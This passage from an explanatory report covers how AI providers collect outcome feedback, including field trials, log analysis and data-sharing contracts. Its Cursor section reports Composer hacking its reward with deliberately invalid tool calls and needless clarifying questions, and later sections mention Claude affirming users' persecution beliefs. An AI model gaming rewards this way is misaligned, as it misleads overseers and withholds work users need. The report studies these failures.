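### Cursor trains on its own users

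Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is an unusual provider because its customers work inside its own product. It can see whether a programmer accepts a piece of code and whether the code is still there later. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5, its models for coding agents, on open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot may get none of the information that Cursor gets about the adapted models.

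Cursor trains its autocomplete tool, Tab, on whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it is worth making only when p is above 25%.

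After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. Getting the same amount of accepted code with fewer interruptions is an improvement, though an acceptance rate doesn't show whether the code worked.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from users' work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is improving.

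In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and believable, but Cursor didn't publish sample sizes or margins of error, or specify how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Agents act by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls. Composer therefore learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it never wrote. The editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed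 the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training but harder to get away with, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a benchmark. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the hacks happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

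The two cases are weak evidence that users expose cheating. Users probably noticed when Composer kept asking questions, but the trick still increased its reward despite their annoyance. Cursor caught it by watching the editing rate. The measures in the A/B test might even have improved. Suppose 90% of edits persist on 80 easy tasks and 40% persist on 20 hard ones, so 80% persist overall. If the agent asks questions on all the hard tasks instead, persistence rises to 90%, although users lose eight edits that they would have kept.

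The claim is more convincing for failures that reach the user quickly. If the code doesn't run, the programmer will find out within minutes and complain, and a simulated user might not react the same way. But nobody complains about a security hole that goes undiscovered for a year, so the edit that contains it counts as a success. The simulated travellers in the test by Williams and colleagues likewise rewarded false booking confirmations.

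Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. It still relies heavily on simulation. For Composer 2.5, it used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its coding tools, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2.

### How much expert feedback a reward model needs

Cursor gets an enormous number of reactions without extra effort. In fields where a useful judgment takes an expert's time, a provider needs to know how few judgments are enough. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* by using a reward model for most of the scoring. To limit reward hacking, they repeatedly collected an expert's written feedback on the latest outputs of the model being trained, updated the reward model and continued training.

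The "expert" was a stronger AI model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by the small open model Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. The percentages below show how much of the improvement from direct training each method achieved with fewer expert judgments.

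| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the reward model's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting the feedback in the prompt took few resources, but for research plans it worked no better than giving no feedback. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, though even the smallest runs started with 3,000 expert judgments and added 1,500 in each later round. A large insurer could supply that many, but a small one probably couldn't.

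When Ye and Benton trained the reward model for stories on the expert's scores alone, the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update. Training the reward model on the expert's written feedback alone worked as well as using both. This suggests that an insurer's written comment, such as "the summary ruled out injuries a day too early", may be much more useful to the provider than a column marked "reopened".

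Ye and Benton also tried choosing the most informative cases for the expert, such as those where the reward model and the expert disagreed most. In the prompt-based tests, this worked no better than choosing at random. A provider could therefore draw one random sample of closed claims and split it, using part to update the reward model and keeping the rest for an audit.

The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and human experts may be less consistent than an AI model. The expert also judged only the text, so the results show how to use less expert input but not how to learn about outcomes. An adjuster with the October file could write the same kind of feedback, but each round needs comments on work from the latest version. If every claim takes seven months to settle, the provider can complete fewer than two rounds a year.

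## Testing and monitoring with what the provider can see

A provider can't delay every new model until the claims it handled have settled, so it tests with exam questions, recruited participants and its own usage logs. These tests measure different things, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

| Question | In the claims example | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer well? | Experts approve the summary it writes from a scripted accident call | Test cases and someone to grade the answers |
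| Do people using it do well? | Adjusters who read the summary set aside the right amount | Recruited people and cases with known answers |
| Does the deployment improve results? | More claims settle correctly than without the assistant | The deployer's records and a comparison group |

A provider can answer the first two questions on its own but needs a deployer to answer the third. The clearest evidence that the answers differ comes from medicine, where researchers have run controlled studies of all three.

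### Good advice that people couldn't use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical knowledge in LLMs with the help people get from them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

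The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
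| The model reads the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model talks to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43% of participants' choices were correct, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

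Part of the loss came from incomplete messages. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

An even larger loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

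A provider with only the conversations would struggle to see either loss. It wouldn't know which symptoms someone had left out, or what that person decided after closing the chat. Tests without real users also missed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. Simulated patients got better results than real people and only weakly predicted real people's results, much like the simulated airline customers that Zhou and colleagues tested.

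The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. More medical knowledge alone could have helped little, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the participants were acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully or panic. The study also measured agreement with doctors rather than recovery, so it can't answer the third question.

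### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work. When a clinician finishes part of a patient's electronic record, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. OpenAI is the provider and Penda is the deployer.

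Two studies tested the tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic and had 108 physicians use the notes to rate 5,666 randomly sampled visits. Penda also phoned patients after eight days to ask whether they felt better. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis.

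*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous trial with 103 clinicians. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which patients had had a "treatment failure", such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

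| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Experts' view of the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan |
| Patients' results, with and without AI | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% treatment failures |
| Patients not reached | About 60% | About 1% |

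In both studies, experts thought that the care had improved, but neither found a significant difference in what happened to patients.

After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the control group.

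The trial was also too small to detect a benefit of that size. Its designers had assumed the tool would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Under their other assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000. So the trial is good evidence against a large short-term benefit, but a small one is still quite possible.

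The experts' ratings also need caution because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the doctors who rated the notes may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. When Korom and colleagues had AI models grade the visits, GPT-4.1's grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that this could be because AI Consult had already used an AI model to check the same notes. A random audit can correct automated grades that are too generous, but if better notes also swayed the physicians, only the patients' results would show it.

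The effect also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. The margins of error for the two reductions overlap, but the share of visits that ended with a red alert also fell, from 35–40% to about 20%. It stayed near 40% for clinicians who weren't shown the alerts. Penda could make that comparison because it ran the tool silently for those clinicians and recorded the alerts.

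In a log of prompts and outputs, a visit can look like a success for the model even when the patient dies. One infant who died during the first month had arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

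Patients' behaviour could mislead a provider too. Of the patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the study, but it makes sense if people are happier when they leave with a prescription. A model trained to keep patients from going elsewhere might learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

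An insurer could copy the trial's design by giving the assistant to randomly chosen adjusters and following every claim until it closes. It might need far fewer cases than Penda did, because wrongly settled claims are more common than treatment failures in Penda's clinics. At world B's settlement rates (70% for the confident version and 88% for the cautious one), about 115 claims per version would usually be enough to detect the difference, even if claims handled by the same adjuster are somewhat similar.

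Agweyu and colleagues plan to publish the model's de-identified inputs and outputs, together with clinical outcomes, within a year of the trial's publication in June 2026. That would give OpenAI and everyone else outcome data that providers usually lack. But the records will come from a May 2025 version of the model, so they will be more useful for learning which kinds of advice clinicians ignore than for judging a current model.

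### What usage logs can reveal

Field trials are slow and cover one deployer at a time. Usage logs cover millions of conversations, and a provider can examine them within days. But the logs contain private information and are far too long for people to read.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's solution, which uses AI models to summarise conversations in bulk:

1. Clio extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. It tells the model that writes the topic summary to leave out private details.
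2. It groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing help down to specific tasks.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, where they can see, for example, which ones are growing or contain many refusals.

Clio also discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Its privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from such summaries.

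Clio is good at finding patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. Each request could look harmless on its own.

Clio is less useful for the insurer. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers, including everyone who uses the API, out of their published results. Even if Anthropic included them, Clio would still treat information that identifies a small organisation as private and remove groups with too few accounts. An insurer might send every call through a single account, so if only that insurer's assistant kept missing hidden damage, Clio would probably discard the pattern.

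Logs also don't record what happens after the conversation ends. Clio could show that many people ask whether a repair estimate is fair, and how many of them complain about the answer, but not what the repairs cost. It could therefore supply some of the usage records that Stein and colleagues propose linking to impacts, but not data on the impacts themselves.

### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

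In *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a provider's logs for conversations that could leave people less in control of their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

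The researchers used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations in Anthropic's consumer app. Models rated each conversation for its potential to cause these three problems and for conditions that could make them worse, such as the user being in a vulnerable state. The researchers then grouped descriptions of the worrying conversations to see what they had in common.

The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The problems were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. It also wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

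The ratings measure only potential, because the researchers usually couldn't see users' values or what users did next. For privacy reasons, they also analysed each chat separately, so they couldn't follow someone from one week to the next. Suppose two people type the same request for a message to a partner. One has thought about it for months and wants help with the wording, while the other is letting the model decide. Their logs would be the same, so their ratings would be too.

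The study found some evidence of actual harm because a few users came back to the same conversation and described it. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported. The researchers could find such cases only when users wrote about them in the same chat, so they couldn't tell how often this harm happens.

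Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. These ratings came from real people, and they fit what Williams and colleagues found when they trained chatbots on simulated users. The users weren't necessarily wrong to be pleased, since some may have got exactly the help they wanted.

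The share of worrying conversations in this feedback rose over the year, especially after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The cause is unclear. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

A follow-up survey would address the largest gap. A month later, Anthropic could ask a random sample of consenting users what they did with the advice and whether they were glad they did it, much as research assistants phoned Penda's patients. People remember and explain their actions imperfectly, but the two people who sent the same message could give different answers.

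### Monitoring without logs

A provider has much less to examine when a customer uses zero data retention or downloads the model's weights. With zero retention, the provider can still test the model it hosts. After a download, others may change the model, and the provider may not know that a copy exists.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes steps developers can take in that situation. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It recommends monitoring modified versions that people publish, abuse of comparable hosted models, and warnings shared between organisations. A provider can also count downloads and send test queries on a schedule.

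| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled test queries | A hosted copy has started to answer differently | What happens to real users |
| Published derivatives | Someone has removed safeguards or adapted the model to a new field | Copies that people keep private |
| Download counts | Rough interest in a release | Whether anyone uses it, and for what |
| Comparable hosted models | Types of misuse that downloaded copies may share | Uses that people avoid on hosted services |

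Suppose the software firm behind the claims assistant fine-tunes an open model, training it further on the firm's own data, and offers it through a public interface. Every Monday, the provider could send it the same 200 invented accident calls and count how many replies recommend looking for hidden damage. If the count fell from 180 to 120 in a week, the provider would know that something had changed. Such checks are useful because, as Tse and colleagues note, even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. But the invented calls involve no real cars, so the test can't show whether the advice leads to correct settlements.

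Published derivatives are easier to inspect because the provider can download them and run any test it likes, but finding them is harder. Developers can embed a "fingerprint" in a model to recognise its descendants, and researchers are building searchable maps of how public models are related. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such tracing methods with some effort. Download counts are the weakest signal, since one company can download a model once and serve millions of people, and an automated system may download it every night without using it.

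Many providers also host their open models and may keep logs of that traffic. They can use these logs to find common mistakes, especially if the hosted and downloaded versions are identical. But the logs are a poor guide to sensitive uses, because people often download a model to keep their data on their own machines. Hospitals and insurers with strict privacy rules, for example, may be missing from the logs. In a staged release, the provider hosts a model before publishing its weights, so it has at least some logs to learn from first.

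Most of these signals concern misuse or changes to the model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that indirect monitoring doesn't make up for the outcomes providers can't see. They ask developers to monitor impact through "available feedback channels", even for models in their safest category, but that phrase doesn't specify most of what developers would have to do.

Open weights make less difference to field trials. Penda's results came from its own records and phone calls, and its tool can run on other companies' models. A provider with no logs could learn just as much from a trial like Penda's if it found a willing deployer.

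### What providers disclose and what they don't know

Outsiders see even less than providers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The least transparent topics included how people use models after release and the effects of that use, along with training data and computing power.

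The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline in what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to collect information themselves for six companies that didn't submit reports. But they also found companies that had stopped publishing information they used to disclose, so some of the decline is real.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, looked more closely at effects on society. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), it reviewed more than 150 documents to assess 13 organisations. The leading ones had made significant progress in sharing usage information, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents, sharing user feedback and supporting research on social impacts. The rest had made limited progress on incidents. The public now has more information than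 ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not about how often harms and serious incidents occur.

This information is missing for several reasons. A provider may have a figure and keep it private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data, since rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Laws or public pressure could get providers to release such figures.

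A provider may also have the raw data without having analysed it. Before Sharma and colleagues' study, Anthropic had the conversations but no published estimate of how often those conversations might disempower people. A disclosure rule would have produced nothing useful until someone did the analysis.

For deployed products, the provider often has no data to analyse. If a law required the provider to publish everything it held about the claims assistant, the October settlement still wouldn't be included. A low score for reporting impact could therefore mean that a company is hiding something, hasn't looked, or has no way of finding out. The transparency index can't distinguish between these cases because it measures only what companies make public.

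For each major use of a model, providers could publish which outcomes they measure, how many cases they follow and which outcomes they don't measure. For insurance claims, a provider might have to report today that it measures whether customers finish filing but not whether claims are settled correctly. Publishing this would be embarrassing, but insurers would learn which of their records the provider most needs.

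## Contracts for sharing outcome data

A *feedback-sharing contract* would set the terms on which a deployer returns outcome signals to a provider. Without one, an insurer could know exactly which records the provider needs and still have no agreement under which to send them. The big providers mostly use their standard business terms to assure customers that nobody will train on their data, and those terms make little provision for results that arrive months after a conversation.

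### What the standard terms allow

By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on paying business customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban it outright, and the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 allows it only if the customer explicitly agrees. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google may use prompts from free accounts to improve its products, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where the paid terms cover everyone. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary from a site that tracks such terms, describe the same defaults in mid-2026.

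Customers can opt in to sharing data with OpenAI, and some get free usage in return. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations that share their traffic get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Those on lower usage tiers get a quarter of that. Customers who share evaluation data get up to seven free test runs a week, and those who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning pay less to use the resulting model. OpenAI introduced the free tokens in December 2024 as an offer lasting about three months, and was still running it in September 2026.

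An insurer probably couldn't make much use of this scheme. Enterprise customers can't share prompts and outputs, and customers with zero data retention can't share anything. OpenAI also asks participants to leave out "sensitive, confidential, or proprietary information", and a claim file is all three. Because OpenAI gives free tokens based on volume, an insurer would receive the same amount for a summary from March whether or not it ever added the October payment. The offers for evaluation and fine-tuning data are more promising, because a customer could build such data from settled claims.

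Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company train on whatever data a participant in its Development Partner Program submits, but *About the Development Partner Program* limits the program to sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A claims assistant's calls therefore don't qualify, although Anthropic stores sessions for up to two years, which would be long enough for most claims to settle. Anthropic gave participants a per-token discount through July 2025, but the current description doesn't mention one.

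Businesses can also use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where Anthropic normally has no access to prompts or outputs. Anthropic may still review the use of some models, called "covered models", for safety.

It is unclear whether these terms would treat a spreadsheet of October payments as feedback or as confidential information. If it is feedback, OpenAI may use it without restriction or compensation, and Anthropic may use it without owing the customer anything. If it is confidential information, Anthropic may use it only to carry out the existing agreement and must destroy it on request. The March conversations are customer content, which Anthropic may not train on, so it could end up with labels it can use but no right to train on the conversations they label.

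The customer also takes on risk by sharing data. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to data the customer provided, and the usual liability cap of 12 months' fees doesn't apply. If the other driver sued Anthropic over medical bills in a shared file, the software firm, as the customer, would generally have to pay unless the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. The firm would presumably want the insurer to cover that cost. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar clause for customer content.

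### Why insurers keep the October file

Better terms wouldn't remove every reason to refuse. The October file contains medical bills, a home address and the insurer's private estimate of the claim's value. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for another, and health data has extra protection. The other driver never agreed to anything with this insurer or with the company that trained its assistant. Deleting the driver's name may not make the file anonymous, because the date and place of a crash can identify the people in it.

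Insurers also fear lawsuits. The provider needs a table that links the assistant's summaries to later underpayments, but a lawyer for underpaid drivers would ask a court to make the insurer hand over the same table. The insurer can reduce this risk by never building it. Some laws require deployers to tell providers about serious incidents, but a routine low settlement would rarely qualify.

Sharing can also help competitors. If this insurer finds that the assistant keeps missing radar sensors and the provider fixes the model, every rival that uses the model gets the fix. *Mechanisms for Data Sharing in Collaborative Causal Inference* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2024) notes that a party that shares unique data may lose a competitive advantage. The insurer can avoid this by fine-tuning a private version. Where Anthropic offers fine-tuning, it treats the data as customer content, so the October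 files would improve only that insurer's model. The software firm also worries that OpenAI, which already sells directly to at least one insurer, Travelers, could use shared records to compete with the firm.

Some deployers don't trust the buyer. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical institution that hesitates to contribute records without credible guarantees of attribution or compensation.

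### Fifty insurers and one model

Suppose 50 insurers use the same model. Sharing a year of outcome records costs an insurer 10 in staff time, legal advice and risk. The provider uses those records to improve the model, which is worth 1 to each of the 50 insurers.

One insurer's records are therefore worth 50 in total, five times what they cost. But the insurer that shares them gets only 1 of that and pays the full 10, so it loses 9 however many others share. If everyone shares, each insurer ends up with 50 − 10 = 40, but any one of them could stop sharing and have 49. If they all reason this way, nobody shares and everyone gets 0.

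With a payment of p for sharing, an insurer takes part if

p + 1 − 10 ≥ 0, so p ≥ 9

Paying all 50 insurers 9 each costs 450 and creates benefits worth 2,500. The provider recovers this cost if it captures at least 18% of those benefits, through higher prices or more customers. That seems feasible if its customers are loyal, but less so if they switch models every few months.

The payment must be higher if the insurer sharing its records competes with the others. Suppose ten of the other insurers are direct rivals, and the sharer loses 0.3 for each rival that gets the improvement. Sharing then costs it another 3, so the payment must be at least 12, which is still far less than the records are worth.

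The numbers are based on the generous assumption that the fiftieth insurer's records help as much as the first's. Forty reports of the same missed sensor aren't forty times as useful as one, so the provider may need only ten or fifteen insurers, ideally chosen to cover different regions and kinds of claims. Free tokens could in principle make up the payment, but OpenAI's offer doesn't tie them to the cost of following up a claim.

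### A contract the insurer could sign

Suppose the insurer's assistant takes 20,000 accident calls a year, and the provider randomly assigns each call to one of two model versions. A workable contract might have these terms:

| Clause | Term for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Separate fields for the amount set aside in March, the final payment, any reopening, and the other driver's recovery according to a phone call six months after settlement |
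| Link to the model | The software firm stores a random ID, the model version and the version of its own instructions with every call |
| Sampling rule | The insurer follows every call whose ID ends in 00 or 50, which is one in 50 |
| Time window | The insurer reports after 3, 12 and 24 months, and marks unsettled claims as open |
| Permitted uses | The provider may test and train models on the records, but may not try to identify people or publish figures for this insurer |
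| Audit | An independent auditor checks 20 random records a year against bank payments and calls the drivers again |
| Liability | The provider gives up its indemnity for records that the insurer supplied lawfully and in good faith |
| Payment | The provider pays $60 for each complete record, whatever the result |

The sampling rule gives the provider about 400 records a year. If around 80% of claims settle correctly, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. It is also enough to detect a gap between the two versions as large as the one in world B. The sample would usually miss a harm that affects one claim in a thousand, so the insurer should also report serious harms outside the sample, in a separate file. Mixing those reports into the random sample would bias it, as volunteered cases do.

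The records would cost the provider $24,000 a year, or $1.2 million for 50 insurers of this size. Paying the same price for every record matters more than the amount. If the provider paid extra for failures, the insurer would have a reason to find more of them, and a bonus for successes would be worse. Because the provider also pays the same for claims still open at each reporting date, the insurer has no reason to settle quickly just to complete a record.

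The outcome definition is probably the hardest clause to negotiate. No database records whether a claim was "settled correctly", so the insurer will prefer measures it already keeps, such as reopened claims. Those measures miss the driver who accepted $3,000 for a $9,000 injury. The phone call catches some of these cases at modest cost, but it needs the driver's consent, and drivers who don't answer may differ from those who do. The insurer should record failed calls as missing instead of dropping the claim.

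The software firm can easily link results to the model if it sets this up in advance, but the link is almost impossible to reconstruct later. Providers update their models and the software firm changes its instructions, so an unlabelled failure in October could have come from any of several combinations of model and instructions. Because the provider's ordinary logs expire after about a month, the firm must also keep the March conversations itself and send them with the results.

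The permitted uses need to cover what happens when the contract ends. The provider can delete the records but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from them. A contract that lets the provider keep models trained before the end date would be more honest than one that promises a complete deletion no one knows how to carry out.

In the liability clause, the provider can promise not to pass its own legal costs to the insurer, but the two companies can't sign away the other driver's right to sue or stop a court from ordering disclosure. The insurer's contract is with the software firm, which has its own contract with the provider, so either all three companies have to sign the clause or both contracts have to contain matching terms.

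### Better models as payment

The $60 price assumes that every insurer has similar costs. Suppose instead that sharing costs 5 for half of the 50 insurers and 30 for the rest, who handle more injuries. A payment of 9 would attract only the first half, and the provider would learn least about the claims with the worst outcomes. To attract the rest, it must pay them 29. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it has to offer 29 to all 50, for a total of 1,450. Paying each insurer just enough to share would cost 825.

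Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules that work even when people have private information and act in their own interests. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to companies that pool data and receive models in return. A coordinator offers a menu of contracts, each pairing a required amount of data with a model of a certain accuracy. The menu must leave every company at least as well off as if it trained a model alone, and must lead each company to prefer the contract meant for companies with its costs.

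For example, suppose the newest model is worth 20 to an insurer and last year's is worth 12. Sharing 100 claims costs a low-cost insurer 2 and a high-cost insurer 5. An insurer that shares nothing gets neither model and ends up with 0.

| Offer | Low-cost insurer's gain | High-cost insurer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share 400 claims, get the newest model | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Share 100 claims, get last year's model | 12 − 2 = 10 | 12 − 5 = 7 |

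Each insurer picks the offer designed for it, so the provider doesn't have to ask about costs. If the second offer also included the newest model, low-cost insurers would gain 18 by taking that offer and would share only 100 claims.

Wang and colleagues also show that the coordinator does not need the weaker model if it can observe every company's costs. It can give all the companies the best model and ask each for the most data it would agree to contribute. When costs are private and there is no contract, it can happen that no company contributes any data.

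Rewarding deployers with better models for sharing outcome data is attractive because each copy costs almost nothing. In insurance, though, this means deliberately giving some policyholders a worse assistant because of a decision their insurer made. That is hard to defend if the newest model misses fewer neck injuries. A provider could encourage sharing about as well with lower prices, early access or help with fine-tuning, without keeping a safety improvement from anyone.

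### When nobody can check the report

Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues propose an auction for data instead. Each data owner states a cost, c. The buyer gives the data a quality score, q, between 0 and 1, and estimates how much they would improve the model, φ. It then ranks the owners by

c / (q × φ)

and buys from those with the lowest figures until it runs out of budget. Each winner receives the highest price it could have asked for and still won.

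Suppose the provider wants records from one of two insurers. Insurer A asks for 10, with q = 0.8 and φ = 5, so its figure is 10 / (0.8 × 5) = 2.5. B asks for 12, with q = 0.6 and φ = 4, so its figure is 12 / (0.6 × 4) = 5. A wins because its figure is lower. It would have won with any price below 20, so the provider pays it 20. A gains nothing by asking for 15, because it would still get 20, and if it asks for 25, it loses the sale. A's best strategy is to state its true cost, whatever B does.

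This is an elegant way to discover costs, but the proof of honesty covers only the price, not the contents of the file. The quality score depends on properties such as typos, repetition, variety and how recent the data are. A tidy file in which every claim is marked "resolved" could score well on most of these and still be false. Estimating φ is a deeper problem, because the provider must test the model against correct outcomes to measure how much the October records improve it. The provider doesn't have those outcomes, which is why it wanted the records.

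Filter and colleagues try to score parties without a known truth to check them against. Each party uses its own data to work out what causes what, such as whether a treatment affects recovery, and is scored by how closely its conclusions match those from everyone's data combined. Five variables have 20 possible effects on one another, so a party that disagrees with the combined analysis on four of them loses 0.2 points, before a finer adjustment for the size of the effects. The method assumes that no party is malicious.

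Agreement between insurers is a risky test of outcome data. If most insurers call a claim resolved when the caller hangs up, their reports will agree and be wrong in the same way. An honest insurer that reports its adjusters have stopped inspecting cars would look like an outlier, even though the provider needs its report most. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues describe related methods, called peer prediction, that reward reports for statistically matching other people's reports. These methods can work better for car crashes than in most fields, because two insurers often hold separate files on the same accident. If one file records no injuries and the other contains three months of physiotherapy bills, someone should investigate.

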